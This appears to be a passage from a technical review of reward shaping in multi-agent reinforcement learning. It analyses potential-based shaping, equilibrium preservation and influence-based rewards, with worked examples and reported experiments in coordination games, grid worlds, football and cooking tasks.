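$$r + \gamma\max_{a'}\big[Q(s',a') + \Phi(s')\big] - \big[Q(s,a) + \Phi(s)\big].$$

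These are the same number, so given the same experience, the two tables always differ by exactly $\Phi(s)$, which is the same for all the actions in a state. A learner that chooses by comparing actions will behave identically in both cases, whether it always takes the best action, takes the best action with occasional random ones, or follows the usual rule that makes better actions more likely. Bahrpeyma warns against assuming that the equivalence carries over to neural networks, which do not keep a separate entry for each state.

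A potential amounts to a first guess about how good each state is. The learner overwrites it with experience, so a bad guess cannot change the best policy, but it can waste a great deal of time. Wiewiora cites earlier results for tasks in which an agent has to reach a goal. If the starting values are too low, the time the agent needs to first find the goal can grow exponentially with the number of states and actions. It grows only polynomially if the starting values are optimistic and the environment has no randomness. A single agent recovers from a bad guess given enough time, but a team may not.

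### From one agent to several

In a team, an agent's best action depends on what the others do. Devlin and Kudenko (2011) therefore asked, in *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems*, whether shaping changes a team's Nash equilibria.

Potential-based shaping does not change a team's Nash equilibria, no matter how many of the agents receive it. If all agents but one keep their policies fixed, the remaining agent faces a single-agent task, in which shaping lowers the return of each of its policies by the same $\Phi(s_0)$. Its best responses therefore stay the same. This holds for every agent, so shaping neither removes nor adds equilibria.

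Lu, Schwartz and Givigi (2011) reached the same result independently in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games*. They let each agent have its own potential, which could be useful in Forced Coordination, where the supplier and the cook do different jobs. They also proved the converse, that an added reward that is not potential-based may change the equilibria in some game.

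When all agents share one task reward, as the cooks do, shaping also preserves the best joint policies, because it subtracts the same amount from every joint policy's return. Devlin and Kudenko add that agents that see only part of the state can use a potential based on their observations. The sum of the shaping rewards telescopes in the same way.

The potential must not depend on what the other agents do. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) illustrates this with the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting, although both would be better off if they cooperated. If each player receives the sum of both rewards, mutual cooperation becomes the only equilibrium. The designer may welcome that result, but the game has changed. The shared credit that helped Urgun and Gungor's supplier also changed the game, by altering what the supplier gained from the cook's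 actions, so no theorem about potentials covers it.

Abboud and Gal used the same best-response argument for rewards that replace the task reward. The equilibria stay the same if, with the partners' policies fixed, the new reward ranks all possible courses of play exactly as the old one did. Their proof assumes an environment without randomness, and their trained network matched the ranking only approximately. With too little exploration, their agents still stepped back and forth. An argument about equilibria could not rule this out because it does not describe how agents learn.

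### A game with a safe way out

Devlin and Kudenko tested their theory on a small game with two agents. The first agent starts by choosing between a safe route and a risky one. The safe route earns 9 points whatever either agent does next. On the risky route, each agent picks one of two actions at the same time as the other. They earn 10 points if their actions match and lose 10 if they don't.

The agents can match on the risky route in two ways, and each is a Nash equilibrium. Taking the safe route is also an equilibrium. A mismatch is not an equilibrium, because either agent could do better by switching to match the other.

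The extra point on the risky route is hard to learn. Against a partner who chooses at random, the route earns 0 on average. To beat the safe 9 points, the agents must match with a probability $p$ such that

$$10p - 10(1-p) > 9, \quad\text{that is,}\quad p > 0.95.$$

Devlin and Kudenko gave the agents a good potential in one set of runs and a deliberately bad one in another. Both potentials are 5 at the start and 10 at the point where the agents have to match. The good one is 15 after a match, and the bad one is 15 after a mismatch. Both are 0 in all other states. There is no discounting, and a third action takes the agents from the outcome back to the start. The shaping rewards on the three steps are as follows:

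| Course of play | Good potential | Bad potential |
|---|---|---|
| Risky route, match | +5, +5, −10 | +5, −10, +5 |
| Risky route, mismatch | +5, −10, +5 | +5, +5, −10 |
| Safe route | −5, 0, +5 | −5, 0, +5 |

Every row adds up to zero under both potentials, so neither one changes the agents' total reward. Both do change the reward on the step where the agents choose. Without shaping, a match earns 10 points on that step and a mismatch earns −10, a difference of 20. The good potential changes these rewards to 15 and −20, which widens the difference to 35 and makes the right choice clearer. The bad potential changes them to 0 and −5, so the two choices differ by only 5 points until the agents have learned what the third step brings.

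The agents used Q-learning for 100,000 episodes, and Devlin and Kudenko repeated each experiment 100 times.

| Extra reward | Where the agents ended up |
|---|---|
| None | Matching on the risky route in 72% of runs |
| Good potential | Matching on the risky route in 100% |
| Bad potential | Matching in 0%; they took the safe route instead |
| Bonuses of 5, 10 and 30, not potential-based | Mismatching |

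After 2,000 episodes, agents with the good potential were more likely to play the best equilibrium than the unshaped agents ever became. Agents with the bad potential settled on the safe route after about 10,000 episodes, while the unshaped agents took about 29,000 to settle.

The bad potential was designed to encourage mismatches by giving them its highest value, but the agents did not learn to mismatch, because a mismatch was never an equilibrium. They learned that the risky route led to poor results, and the first agent stopped taking it. After that, they had no chance to practise matching.

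In the last row, the experimenters gave bonuses of 5, 10 and 30 points for entering the start, the matching point and the mismatch, and never subtracted them afterwards. Without the 5 points that everybody gets, a mismatch now earned $10 - 10 + 30 = 30$, a match $10 + 10 = 20$ and the safe route 9. The agents learned to mismatch. More exploration would not have helped, because the reward itself was wrong.

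Grześ showed that potential-based shaping can produce the same failure if an episode ends in a state that keeps its potential. Suppose the game stops after two actions, before the agents have to leave the outcome, and a mismatch keeps its potential $M$. A mismatch then earns $M - 10$. If $M$ is above 20, this is more than the 10 points for a match, and the game has a new, unintended equilibrium.

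The experiment shows convincingly that shaping can change which equilibrium a team reaches, but it is much weaker evidence of how often shaping helps. The game has six states, and the good potential gives the highest value to the outcome already known to be best. Someone designing a potential for a large kitchen has to guess, and could choose one closer to the bad potential without realising it.

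### The equilibria that were there before

Sometimes no potential can help the agents coordinate. In Claus and Boutilier's climbing game, the agents make one simultaneous choice and the game ends. The only state before the end is the start, so even the ideal potential just subtracts 11 from every outcome. The best result drops from 11 to 0 and the worst from −30 to −41, and the agents are exactly as likely as before to get stuck at the second-best equilibrium. The potential in the matching game could help because the agents passed through a state that revealed whether they had matched.

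In Forced Coordination, two idle cooks are a Nash equilibrium with a return of zero, even without a bonus. If the cook by the pot stands still, the supplier cannot earn anything by bringing onions, and if the supplier stands still, the cook has nothing to put in the pot.

Potential-based shaping cannot remove a poor equilibrium that the task already had. A supplier who sets out ten onions for an idle partner may earn a reward for each one, but later penalties cancel those rewards by the end of the episode. Because the rewards come first, shaping can still keep the supplier setting out onions long enough for the other cook to learn to use the pot. Whether that happens depends on the potential, the learning algorithm and chance. Shaping is guaranteed not to create new false goals, such as an endless exchange of onions, but the team may still settle on a poor equilibrium of the original task.

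## Does potential-based shaping work better in practice?

Potential-based shaping helps some learners and hinders others, and a designer can't tell from the guarantee which to expect. The guarantee means that shaping preserves the best policies, but this doesn't help a team that never finds a good policy. Researchers have tested shaping in grid worlds, simulated robots, football and foraging games. The results depend mostly on how good the potential is, but also on seemingly trivial details, such as whether a constant is added to it.

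### A perfect potential can still fail

In *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Müller and Kudenko (2025) gave agents the ideal potential, $V^*$, in a 25-by-25 grid, so the best actions earned a shaped reward of zero and all others earned less. Two of the four kinds of agent they tested still had not learned the route after 100,000 steps.

The agents differed only in the initial estimates in their Q-learning tables. If every estimate starts at 1, even the best action turns out worse than estimated, so the agent keeps switching to actions it has tried less. If every estimate starts at −1, a mediocre action can look better than the untried ones, and the agent repeats it. Both of these agents failed. An agent that started at zero learned quickly but took much longer to stabilize, because good actions and untried ones had the same estimate.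 Starting slightly below zero, at −0.01, solved that problem.

In general, when an agent first tries an action, its estimate rises only if

$$r + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s) > (1-\gamma)\,Q_0,$$

where $r$ is the task reward for the step and $Q_0$ is the starting estimate. A designer wants this to be true for steps that raise the potential and false for all other steps. Müller and Kudenko get closer to that by adding $b/(\gamma-1)$ to the potential of every state except the final ones. This adds exactly $b$ to the reward for each ordinary step, and they choose

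$$b = (1-\gamma)\,Q_0 - r.$$

The shift changes neither the ranking of the states nor the best policy. In a second grid experiment, where only the goal gave a reward, agents with the matching shift learned the best route very quickly. Agents with the other shifts had made no progress after 250,000 steps, although those shifts also left the best policy unchanged.

The shift can cause trouble when an episode ends before the agent reaches the goal. In another version of the grid, each step gave a reward of −1 and $\gamma$ was 0.95. With starting estimates of zero, the formula gives $b = 1$, which lowers the potential of ordinary states by 20. Final states keep a potential of zero, so the shift adds 20 points to the step that ends the episode, even if time has run out. Over a whole episode the shift adds the same total for every policy, but some agents didn't learn this within the training time.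 They kept returning to squares where earlier episodes had timed out, while other agents with the same reward soon found the goal. Episodes in the soup kitchen always end by timing out, so a large constant could mislead cooks in a similar way.

Scaling the potential up or down cannot replace the shift. If ordinary steps earn nothing and the estimates start at zero, the potential has to stay between zero and the reward for reaching the goal, because otherwise reaching the goal looks like a loss.

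Neural networks make the matching less exact because their estimates for unvisited states drift during training. Müller and Kudenko still found the expected pattern in Mountain Car, where a car must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley and loses a point per step. They used the car's speed as the potential. The agent solved the task reliably over ten runs only with shifts of $b = 0$ and $b = 1$, and $b = 1$, which cancels the lost point, worked best. In the pole-balancing task, shaping with any shift of zero or below beat learning without shaping, while every positive shift left the agent's score close to zero.

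### The cost of a high potential

Discounting also penalises an agent for staying in a promising state. Suppose the kitchen's potential is 10 and carrying a soup one square closer to the serving area raises it by 0.05. With $\gamma = 0.99$, that step earns

$$0.99 \times 10.05 - 10 \approx -0.05.$$

At a potential of 10, a step has to raise the potential by more than about 0.10 to earn a positive reward. Standing still earns −0.10, so walking is the better choice. But a cook that has tried both, and whose other estimates are still zero, will prefer an action it has never tried.

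Jeon's team at MIT met a related problem when they trained a simulated humanoid robot to run. Jeon, Heim and colleagues, in *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion* (2023), found that learning was unstable with the usual discount in the shaping formula, so they used $\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ instead. They acknowledge that this gives up the guarantee. The departure is small, though, because

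$$\Phi(s') - \Phi(s) = \big[\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)\big] + (1-\gamma)\,\Phi(s').$$

Because the learner's discount factor was 0.99, the robot received proper potential-based shaping plus a direct reward equal to 1% of the potential at every step.

The experiment compared potential-based shaping with adding the whole potential directly to the reward at every step. The task was to follow commands for speed and turning, and both versions also encouraged an upright body, a height of 0.60 metres and symmetrical legs. Training with potential-based shaping was only slightly faster and led to slightly higher scores on the original reward. The final scores of its ten runs were closer together, with a variance of 0.946, compared with 1.905 for direct rewards and 2.025 for no shaping.

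The methods differed more clearly in how sensitive they were to tuning. When Jeon and colleagues varied the weight of each extra reward from a tenth to ten times its original value, the potential-based version changed far less than the version with direct rewards. With large direct rewards, the robot neglected its commands in order to collect the rewards. Even at the tuned weights, the robot with direct rewards ran at an average height of 0.596 metres, almost exactly the target, while the robot with potential-based shaping averaged 0.639. This fits the theory, since only the direct reward changes the best policy. Easier tuning is the most practical argument for potentials here, because a designer rarely knows the right size for a bonus in advance.

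### When each agent approaches its own food

A potential can reward each agent for sensible progress and still send teammates in different directions. Urgun and Gungor tested such a potential in Level-Based Foraging, a game played on a 10-by-10 grid with three pieces of food. Two agents must stand next to each piece and load it together. The manual reward was the discounted difference in each agent's distance to its nearest food.

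Suppose two pieces of food lie eight squares apart in a row, and each agent stands between them, three squares from a different piece. Whichever piece they choose as a shared target, the farther agent has five squares to cover. If each agent steps towards its nearest food instead, both earn a positive reward, but the farther agent then has six squares to cover to reach a shared target. If they carry on, they end up beside different pieces, and neither can load anything.

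Urgun and Gungor measured how much the reward encouraged this before their language model repaired it, as in the kitchen. The table gives the average reward for two kinds of step, along with the final results over five seeds.

| Extra reward | Step towards own food, away from shared target | Step towards shared target | Final return | Episodes with all food collected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0.704 ± 0.316 | 46.0% |
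| Manual | +0.056 | +0.031 | 0.664 ± 0.215 | 43.3% |
| Repaired | −0.010 | +0.086 | 0.882 ± 0.069 | 75.3% |

The manual reward gave nearly twice as much for the step that split the team as for the step that brought it together. It sped up learning, and teams trained with it averaged nearly twice the return of unshaped teams over the whole of training. Their final return was slightly lower, by 0.04. That gap is only about a quarter of its standard error, so the result shows no final benefit but isn't good evidence of harm.

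The repaired reward beat the manual one by 0.218, or about 2.2 standard errors. Its lead over no shaping was only about 1.2 standard errors, because some unshaped teams did very well and others very badly. The comparison with the manual reward is also not simply between two potentials, since the language model was free to write other kinds of reward. The repaired reward may therefore lack the guarantee of potential-based shaping.

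The manual reward has the potential-based form, but it may not meet every condition of the theorem. The software clips extra rewards to between −1 and 1, which could stop them cancelling. The clipping probably never took effect, though. The average of 0.056 is close to 1/18, and the longest distance on this grid is 18 squares, so the reward seems to divide distances by 18. If so, it would always stay within the limits.

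A bigger uncertainty is whether the potential drops to zero at the end of the episode, which Urgun and Gungor do not specify. If it doesn't, an agent that finishes four squares nearer to food keeps about 0.22 points on the last step, while its share of the reward for one piece of food is about 0.17. Agents would then have a reason to end up close to food even if they never loaded it. Even if the potential did drop to zero, basing it on the nearest food would still draw the agents apart early in training. A better potential would use the distance from the shared target to the farther agent.

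### Potentials for football teams

An older study, *Multi-Agent, Reward Shaping for RoboCup KeepAway* (Devlin, Grześ and Kudenko, 2011), also used potentials that take teammates into account. In this football task, players learned to win the ball from a team trying to keep it. One potential encouraged them to spread out. Another encouraged one player to tackle while the others marked opponents, and a third combined the two. The players could still abandon these roles if something else worked better.

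Devlin and colleagues found that, over at least 25 repeats, shaped teams settled on a joint policy sooner than unshaped ones in games of three against two and four against three. In the larger game, the shaped teams also ended up winning the ball faster. Devlin and colleagues chose the two graphs of these results to illustrate the benefits, so the graphs are a poor guide to how often shaping helps. They warn that a misleading potential could worsen the final result, but they had measured this harm only in the small coordination game, with a deliberately bad potential.

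A potential for a full eleven-a-side match is harder to write. In *Vision-Based Generic Potential Function for Policy Alignment in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) computed one with CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with text. They drew the state of the pitch as a picture and used CLIP to compare it with a sentence such as "the home players show cooperative attacking tactics". A closer match gave a higher potential. After every 50 rounds of training, another model received a replay and chose the next sentence from a prepared list.

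The task reward came only from goals. Against the harder computer-controlled opponent, the shaped MAPPO teams eventually won more often than the plain MAPPO teams, which stopped improving after about 15 million steps. In the plain teams, one player dribbled towards the goal while the others drifted to the edges of the pitch. Against the easier opponent, the shaped teams learned more slowly but still won more often by the end of training.

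Ma and colleagues also tried a potential based on expected threat, a rating of positions on the pitch that they calculated from 2018 World Cup data. Although expected threat measures attacking progress reasonably well, learning in the harder match levelled off at about the same time as it did without shaping. Expected threat normally rates the ball's position, which may be why it did little to organise the ten players without the ball.

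The choice of sentence affected how the teams played. A team that kept an attacking sentence throughout training took more shots, and a team that kept a dribbling sentence passed more. These teams were still learning, so the potential could steer them towards quite different ways to play.

### Searching for a potential

A designer can test several potentials during training instead of committing to one. *LLM-ALSO* (Wu, Zheng and Xiong, 2026) does this in Level-Based Foraging. Its potential is a weighted sum of six measures, including exploration, approach to food and whether enough agents are in place to load it. One language model diagnoses problems in the team's behaviour, and another proposes new sets of weights. The system then does short training runs with the proposed sets and one with the old weights, and adopts a new set only if it does better.

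The next table shows task return averaged over training, so faster learning gives a higher number. MAPPO and QMIX, another standard algorithm for teams, each learned two of the tasks shown.

| Task and algorithm | No shaping | Fixed potential | One model's choice, then fixed | LLM-ALSO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 agents, 1 food, MAPPO | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| 3 agents, 4 foods, MAPPO | 0.42 | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.72 |
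| 2 agents, 1 food, QMIX | 0.23 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.32 |
| 3 agents, 4 foods, QMIX | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.04 |

The fixed potential helped MAPPO but not QMIX, so a potential that suits one algorithm may not suit another. In the hardest task, QMIX learned little with any of the potentials.

LLM-ALSO's lead comes partly from extra training. For the larger MAPPO task, the search used six trial runs of 850,000 steps and 14 of 500,000, about 12 million steps, to produce a training run of 10 million. The reported run also continues from the best of these trials, so it benefits from that trial's luck as well as its weights. A fair test would give unshaped teams several attempts too and keep the best.

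Wu and colleagues do not assume that their rewards preserve the best policies, because the potential also depends on a memory of events such as failed attempts to load food. They turn shaping off when they measure performance. This shows whether shaping helped, but the agents still keep whatever they learned from it.

### Potentials that depend on actions

Designers often find it easier to say which action is good than to rate every state. Wiewiora, with Garrison Cottrell and Charles Elkan, therefore extended potentials to actions in 2003, in a method called potential-based advice. The extra reward is

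$$\gamma\,\Phi(s', a') - \Phi(s, a),$$

where $a'$ is the agent's next action. The sum still telescopes, but what remains is $\Phi(s,a)$, which differs between actions. The agent has to add it back before it compares them.

Suppose picking up an onion is worth 20 points in the long run and waiting is worth 18. The designer gives picking up a potential of 5 and waiting a potential of 0. After training, the shaped estimates are 15 for picking up and 18 for waiting. An agent that doesn't add the 5 back when choosing an action will wait, even though the potentials correctly favored picking up.

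Harutyunyan and colleagues tried in 2015 to convert any bonus into this form. Their method learns a potential alongside the policy, using the designer's bonus with its sign reversed as the reward. Once this potential settles,

$$\Phi(s,a) = -R_{\text{bonus}} + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[\Phi(s',a')\big],$$

so the shaping reward works out, on average, to exactly $R_{\text{bonus}}$. The agent would receive the bonus the designer wanted, and Harutyunyan and colleagues argued that the best policy would stay the same as long as the potential started at zero.

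*Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues, 2020), which Harutyunyan co-authored, showed that this argument was wrong, because the agent has to add back the current potential, not the initial one. If it adds back nothing, it learns from the original bonus, so a bonus for passing an onion back and forth would still encourage the loop.

Behboudian and colleagues confirmed the error in a grid of four squares, with a bonus for moving away from the goal. Agents using the 2015 method never learned the best route, even with more exploration, but agents that added back the current potential did. When the bonus instead rewarded moves towards the goal, agents using the corrected method learned more slowly than agents given no advice. The potential kept falling as the agent learned about the bonus, so adding back its latest value made the recommended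 actions look worse.

Their alternative, policy-invariant explicit shaping (PIES), keeps the task reward and the advice separate. The agent learns a value for each and picks actions by a weighted sum, and the weight on the advice falls steadily to zero. PIES sped up learning with good advice in the 20-by-20 grid and in pole balancing, and agents recovered from bad advice in the small grid. However, the experimenters faded bad advice over 5 episodes and good advice over 50, and someone who doesn't know how good the advice is could not choose the speed so well.

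### Paying a bonus now and subtracting it later

A designer can also make a bonus cancel out without a learned potential by giving it immediately and subtracting it later, adjusted for discounting. In *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation*, Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2024) proved that this preserves the best policies as long as the bonus does not depend on future actions. They tried subtracting each bonus after one step, after ten steps or at the end of the episode.

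They tested this on a curiosity bonus, which rewards an agent for visiting places it has rarely been. The agent had to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps. The results below are from the setting with the largest bonus.

| Extra reward | Training steps needed (millions) | Steps per episode afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None | Never learned | 635 |
| Curiosity bonus | 6.07 | 62.0 |
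| Subtracted after ten steps | 1.18 | 37.6 |
| Subtracted at the end | Never learned | 635 |
| Subtracted at the end, after removing the average bonus | 1.26 | 51.2 |

The plain bonus helped the agent find the goal but also encouraged it to take longer to get there. Subtracting the bonus after ten steps removed most of this delay. Subtracting it at the end has the same guarantee, but failed completely unless the experimenters first subtracted the average bonus from each individual bonus. The reported spread is across 16 copies of the environment running in parallel, so it does not show how much the results depend on the random seed.

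Long episodes make the final subtraction very large. In a 400-step episode with $\gamma = 0.99$, a one-point bonus on the first step requires a deduction of about 55 points on the last. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (Forbes, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports this problem in *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game where agents rarely score by chance. Agents whose curiosity bonuses were subtracted at the end of the episode never scored. Agents whose bonuses were subtracted one step later scored less than those with the plain curiosity bonus. PIES did well at first, but its scores fell as the bonus faded and never recovered.

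Forbes and colleagues then tried correcting the bonus only where it would change the agent's choice. Their method, ADOPS, estimates the task reward and the curiosity reward separately. If an action looks worse than the agent's usual behaviour on the task reward, ADOPS lowers the bonus until the action also looks worse overall. If the action looks at least as good, ADOPS raises the bonus where necessary. The bonus can therefore continue throughout training, and its total can depend on what the agent does, which ordinary potentials do not allow.

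All versions of ADOPS beat the earlier methods that preserve the best policies. The version that phased in the corrections also beat the plain curiosity bonus (p = 0.038, 20 runs each). ADOPS's guarantee depends on accurate value estimates and a learner that settles on a stable policy, and neither condition holds early in training. The experiment also had only one agent. In a team, the value of an action changes as teammates learn, so accurate estimates would be harder to get.

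## Does rewarding influence on teammates avoid the problem?

Influence shaping avoids part of the problem. It rewards an agent only for making a teammate's response more likely, so a well-rehearsed exchange of onions earns much less than it would under a handoff bonus. But influence shaping lacks the guarantee that potential-based shaping has, and an agent can influence its teammates without helping the team.

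### Influence in any direction

Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, rewarded agents for changing what others do. Their method compares two sets of probabilities for a teammate's next action $a$. One takes into account what the agent actually did, $a^k$, and the other averages over everything the agent might have done. The reward is a standard measure of how far apart the two are, the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

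$$\sum_a p(a \mid a^k)\,\log\frac{p(a \mid a^k)}{p(a)}.$$

Suppose a cook is equally likely to turn towards the pot or away from it. The supplier earns 0.37 if its action raises the chance of either turn to 90%, even if the cook becomes more likely to turn away. Jaques and colleagues acknowledge that an agent may be able to influence another "in a non-cooperative way". *Reciprocal Reward Influence Encourages Cooperation From Self-Interested Agents* (2024) similarly criticises this measure because it cannot single out changes that matter for the task.

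Jaques and colleagues tested influence rewards in two games where agents collect apples for themselves but do better if they cooperate. In Cleanup, apples grow only if an agent cleans a river, and in Harvest, they stop growing back if the agents pick too many. Influence rewards raised the group's total reward in both games. In one Cleanup run, the agent rewarded for influence moved only when it was going for an apple, so the others could infer from its movements that there were apples they could not see.

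Xiang, Cross and colleagues (2023), in *From Centralized to Self-Supervised*, found a much smaller benefit. In their version of Cleanup, influence rewards did only slightly better than no extra reward and about as well as a curiosity bonus. But they trained for at most a million steps, while Jaques and colleagues took at least 20 million to bring the influence reward up to full strength.

*Influence-Based Multi-Agent Exploration* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes how much an agent influences a teammate from how valuable that influence is. Its EITI reward measures how much an agent changes where a teammate goes next. Its EDTI reward also takes into account how much reward the teammate can expect afterwards. The paper compares the two in a maze where one agent has to stand on a switch to open doors for the other. Three doors lead to side rooms, but only one of these rooms earns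 the team a reward. After 7,400 training updates, EITI still treated all three doors equally, while EDTI picked out the useful one and led to better scores.

Both rewards did well when influencing a teammate also meant making progress. In another task, two agents had to push a box that moved only if they pushed together. Agents with either reward learned to move it, because moving the box was how they influenced each other, while other methods earned almost nothing. Wang and colleagues found that EITI does better than EDTI when every interaction is useful, because EDTI's value estimates are noisy early in training.

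*PMIC* (2022) shows that rewarding influence can lead agents to repeat poor play if the influence was measured on poor play. In its experiment, a network learned to measure how closely agents' actions depended on the state, and that measure was used as a reward for new agents. The new agents soon caught the best target when the network had learned from teams that caught it, but settled for a worse target when the network had learned from teams that settled for that one.

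### How Sheng and Paleja calculate influence

Sheng and Paleja's version looks for one particular response from a teammate. It starts with the salient action, the one expected to change the kitchen most:

$$a_t^* = \arg\max_a\; \mathbb{E}\big[\,\lVert \Phi(o_{t+1}) - \Phi(o_t)\rVert \;\big|\; o_t,\, a\,\big].$$

Here $o_t$ is the cooks' joint observation at step $t$, and $\Phi$ lists where the cooks and objects are and who is holding what. The label $y_j$ is 1 if teammate $j$ takes the salient action at least once in the next $K$ steps, and 0 otherwise. Sheng and Paleja use $K = 4$.

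Two neural networks learn to predict this label from the team's recent play. The first, $\omega_j$, uses only the observation. The second, $q_{i\to j}$, also uses the action that agent $i$ has just taken. With $n$ agents, the influence reward for agent $i$ is

$$r_i^{\text{inf}} = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\max\big(q_{i\to j} - \omega_j,\; 0\big).$$

Suppose a supplier in a team of three sets an onion on the counter. This raises the nearest cook's predicted chance of following up from 20% to 50% and lowers the other cook's from 60% to 55%. The differences are 0.30 and −0.05. The formula replaces the negative difference with zero and averages the results, so the supplier's influence reward is $(0.30 + 0)/2 = 0.15$.

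Sheng and Paleja multiply this by a weight of 5, which gives 0.75 points. Their algorithm then averages all the agents' rewards into one team reward. If the other two cooks earned no influence reward on that step, the supplier's action adds 0.25 points to the team reward. The formula calculates who influenced whom, but averaging removes that information from the training reward.

The label is also cruder than the idea behind it, because the cooks have only six actions and use the same "interact" to pick up an onion, put it down or serve a soup. If interacting is the salient action, a cook who immediately passes the onion back counts as following up just as much as one who puts it in the pot. The salient action is the one that causes the biggest change, whether or not that change helps the cooks finish a soup.

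### Why the rewards do not cancel

Potential-based shaping subtracts the reward for progress when an agent undoes that progress, but influence shaping does not. Suppose a supplier with one teammate sets an onion down, raising the chance of a follow-up from 20% to 50%, and then removes it, lowering the chance back to 20%. The two differences are 0.30 and −0.30, but the formula replaces the negative one with zero, so the supplier keeps the 0.30 and can try the same thing again.

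Removing the cut-off at zero would bring back the penalties, but the sum still would not telescope. It would telescope only if the prediction at the end of one step were the starting point for the next. Each step begins a new four-step window and may have a different salient action, so the predictions do not cancel. The policy-invariance theorem therefore does not cover this reward, with or without the cut-off.

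Forbes and colleagues warned in an earlier paper, *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (2024), that learned rewards often change the best policies by accident. Sheng and Paleja did not use that paper's remedy, which is to give the reward now and subtract it later, but a designer could try it. The remedy requires a reward that does not depend on future actions. The influence reward very nearly qualifies because it depends on the current observation and action, and its only link to the future is that the predictors learn from the same play they then score.

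### What a routine earns

Although nothing makes the agents repay the reward, it shrinks as their behaviour becomes predictable. Suppose the cook by the pot follows up 50% of the time when the supplier sets an onion down and 10% of the time when it does not. If the supplier sets the onion down with probability $p$, an accurate baseline prediction is $0.5p + 0.1(1-p)$. The reward for setting it down, before weighting, is then

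$$0.5 - \big[0.5p + 0.1(1-p)\big] = 0.4\,(1-p).$$

| Chance that the supplier sets the onion down | Baseline chance of a follow-up | Influence reward for setting it down |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 20% | 0.30 |
| 50% | 30% | 0.20 |
| 90% | 46% | 0.04 |
| 100% | 50% | 0 |

With influence shaping, unlike with an event bonus, two cooks who always pass an onion back and forth would earn nothing as long as the predictions are accurate. This is the best reason to expect less farming. In practice, the cooks still take some random actions and the predictors lag behind their behaviour, so passing the onion back and forth could earn a little.

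The same calculation shows that influence shaping can change which policy is best. A supplier that always sets the onion down at once earns no influence reward. A second supplier, which sets it down with probability one half at each step, earns 0.20 when it does so, which is 1 point after weighting and 0.5 after averaging over two cooks. It waits one step on average, and if the soup is 30 steps away, that delay lowers its return by about 0.15 points. The second supplier therefore gets the higher training return, although its soup arrives later.

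The example shows that the guarantee fails, but a supplier trained with MAPPO would not necessarily learn to hesitate. Each update treats the calculated rewards as fixed, and setting the onion down earns more than waiting, so the supplier sets it down more often until the reward fades.

The label adds another limit, because three salient actions by a teammate within four steps count only once. However, a new four-step window starts at every step, so one follow-up can fall within four overlapping windows and raise the predictions for all of them. There is also no limit on how many follow-ups can count in an episode.

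The reward was also small in Sheng and Paleja's runs, at a few thousandths of a point per step after weighting. In principle, the formula allows up to 5 points per step, because the difference between two probabilities can be as large as 1.

*MAGIC* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves that a bonus leaves the best policy in place if that policy beats every other by more than the largest total bonus. At 5 points per step and $\gamma = 0.99$, the largest total is $5/(1-0.99) = 500$ points, so this result gives no protection here. Even a tiny bonus can fail this condition, because some other policy is usually almost as good as the best one. In the example, the prompt supplier beats the hesitant one on the task by only 0.15 points per onion.

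### Influence that helps the task

Influencing teammates does not always help the task, so several researchers have tried to reward only influence that does. MAGIC uses a learned model to compare what happens to teammates after the agent's action with what would have happened had it acted differently. It multiplies the difference by a gate between 0 and 1, which rises when the team's situation, judged by the task reward alone, improves more than expected.

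In a game where five agents chase prey, the average return was 57.6 with the gate and 47.3 without it. On three StarCraft battle maps, teams won 88.8% of the time with the gate, 84.4% without it, and 75.6% with plain MAPPO. The ungated reward accounted for about two-thirds of the improvement over plain MAPPO on these maps, so influence often helped there even without a check on its value.

The gate only partly suppresses the reward for useless influence. It equals 0.5 for a step that is average by the task's standard, so influence on such a step still earns half its reward. A gate that closed fully at the average would be stricter, but it might also withhold reward from actions that help only much later.

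*Addressing Exogenous Variability in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Byeon and colleagues, 2026) ties influence to the task in a different way. Its method, LEICA, trains teams to face opponents that use varying strategies, and gives more weight to changes that both affect the opponents' later behaviour and matter to the team's estimated return. Kim and colleagues added the second condition because influence alone could favour changes that provoke a response but do not improve performance. As in MAGIC, this check depends on how accurately future return is estimated.

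### Steering towards better teams

Sheng and Paleja bring in task performance at a later stage, when they train an agent to work with unfamiliar partners. They first train five teams with influence shaping and a second reward for behaving differently from the other teams. A neural network then learns to recognise each team from 20 steps of play. During later training, it estimates the probability $p_t(m)$ that the current play comes from team $m$. If $S(m)$ is that team's score, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the quality of the current play $h_t$ is

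$$Q(h_t) = \sum_m p_t(m)\,S(m).$$

The steering reward is half of any improvement over the next ten steps:

$$0.5\,\max\big(Q(h_{t+10}) - Q(h_t),\; 0\big).$$

This looks much more like potential-based shaping, because it compares the same quantity at two different times. Ignoring discounting, rises and falls in quality would cancel without the cut-off at zero, except for the first and last ten steps. The cut-off removes the penalty for falls, so an agent can lose quality and then earn a reward for regaining it.

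Suppose the quality alternates between 0.4 for ten steps and 0.6 for ten steps. Each step in the worse half earns $0.5 \times 0.2 = 0.1$ points because the quality is higher ten steps later, and each step in the better half earns nothing. This adds up to 1 point per 20-step cycle and 20 points over a 400-step episode, as much as delivering a soup. A team that kept the quality at 0.6 throughout would earn no steering reward.

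These swings are larger than usual. Sheng and Paleja put the typical improvement at about a hundredth, which would add roughly two points per episode. They report no agents that learned to alternate, and an agent would lose task reward by playing badly half the time. But the formula has no penalty for getting worse, so only the small size of the steering reward discourages alternating.

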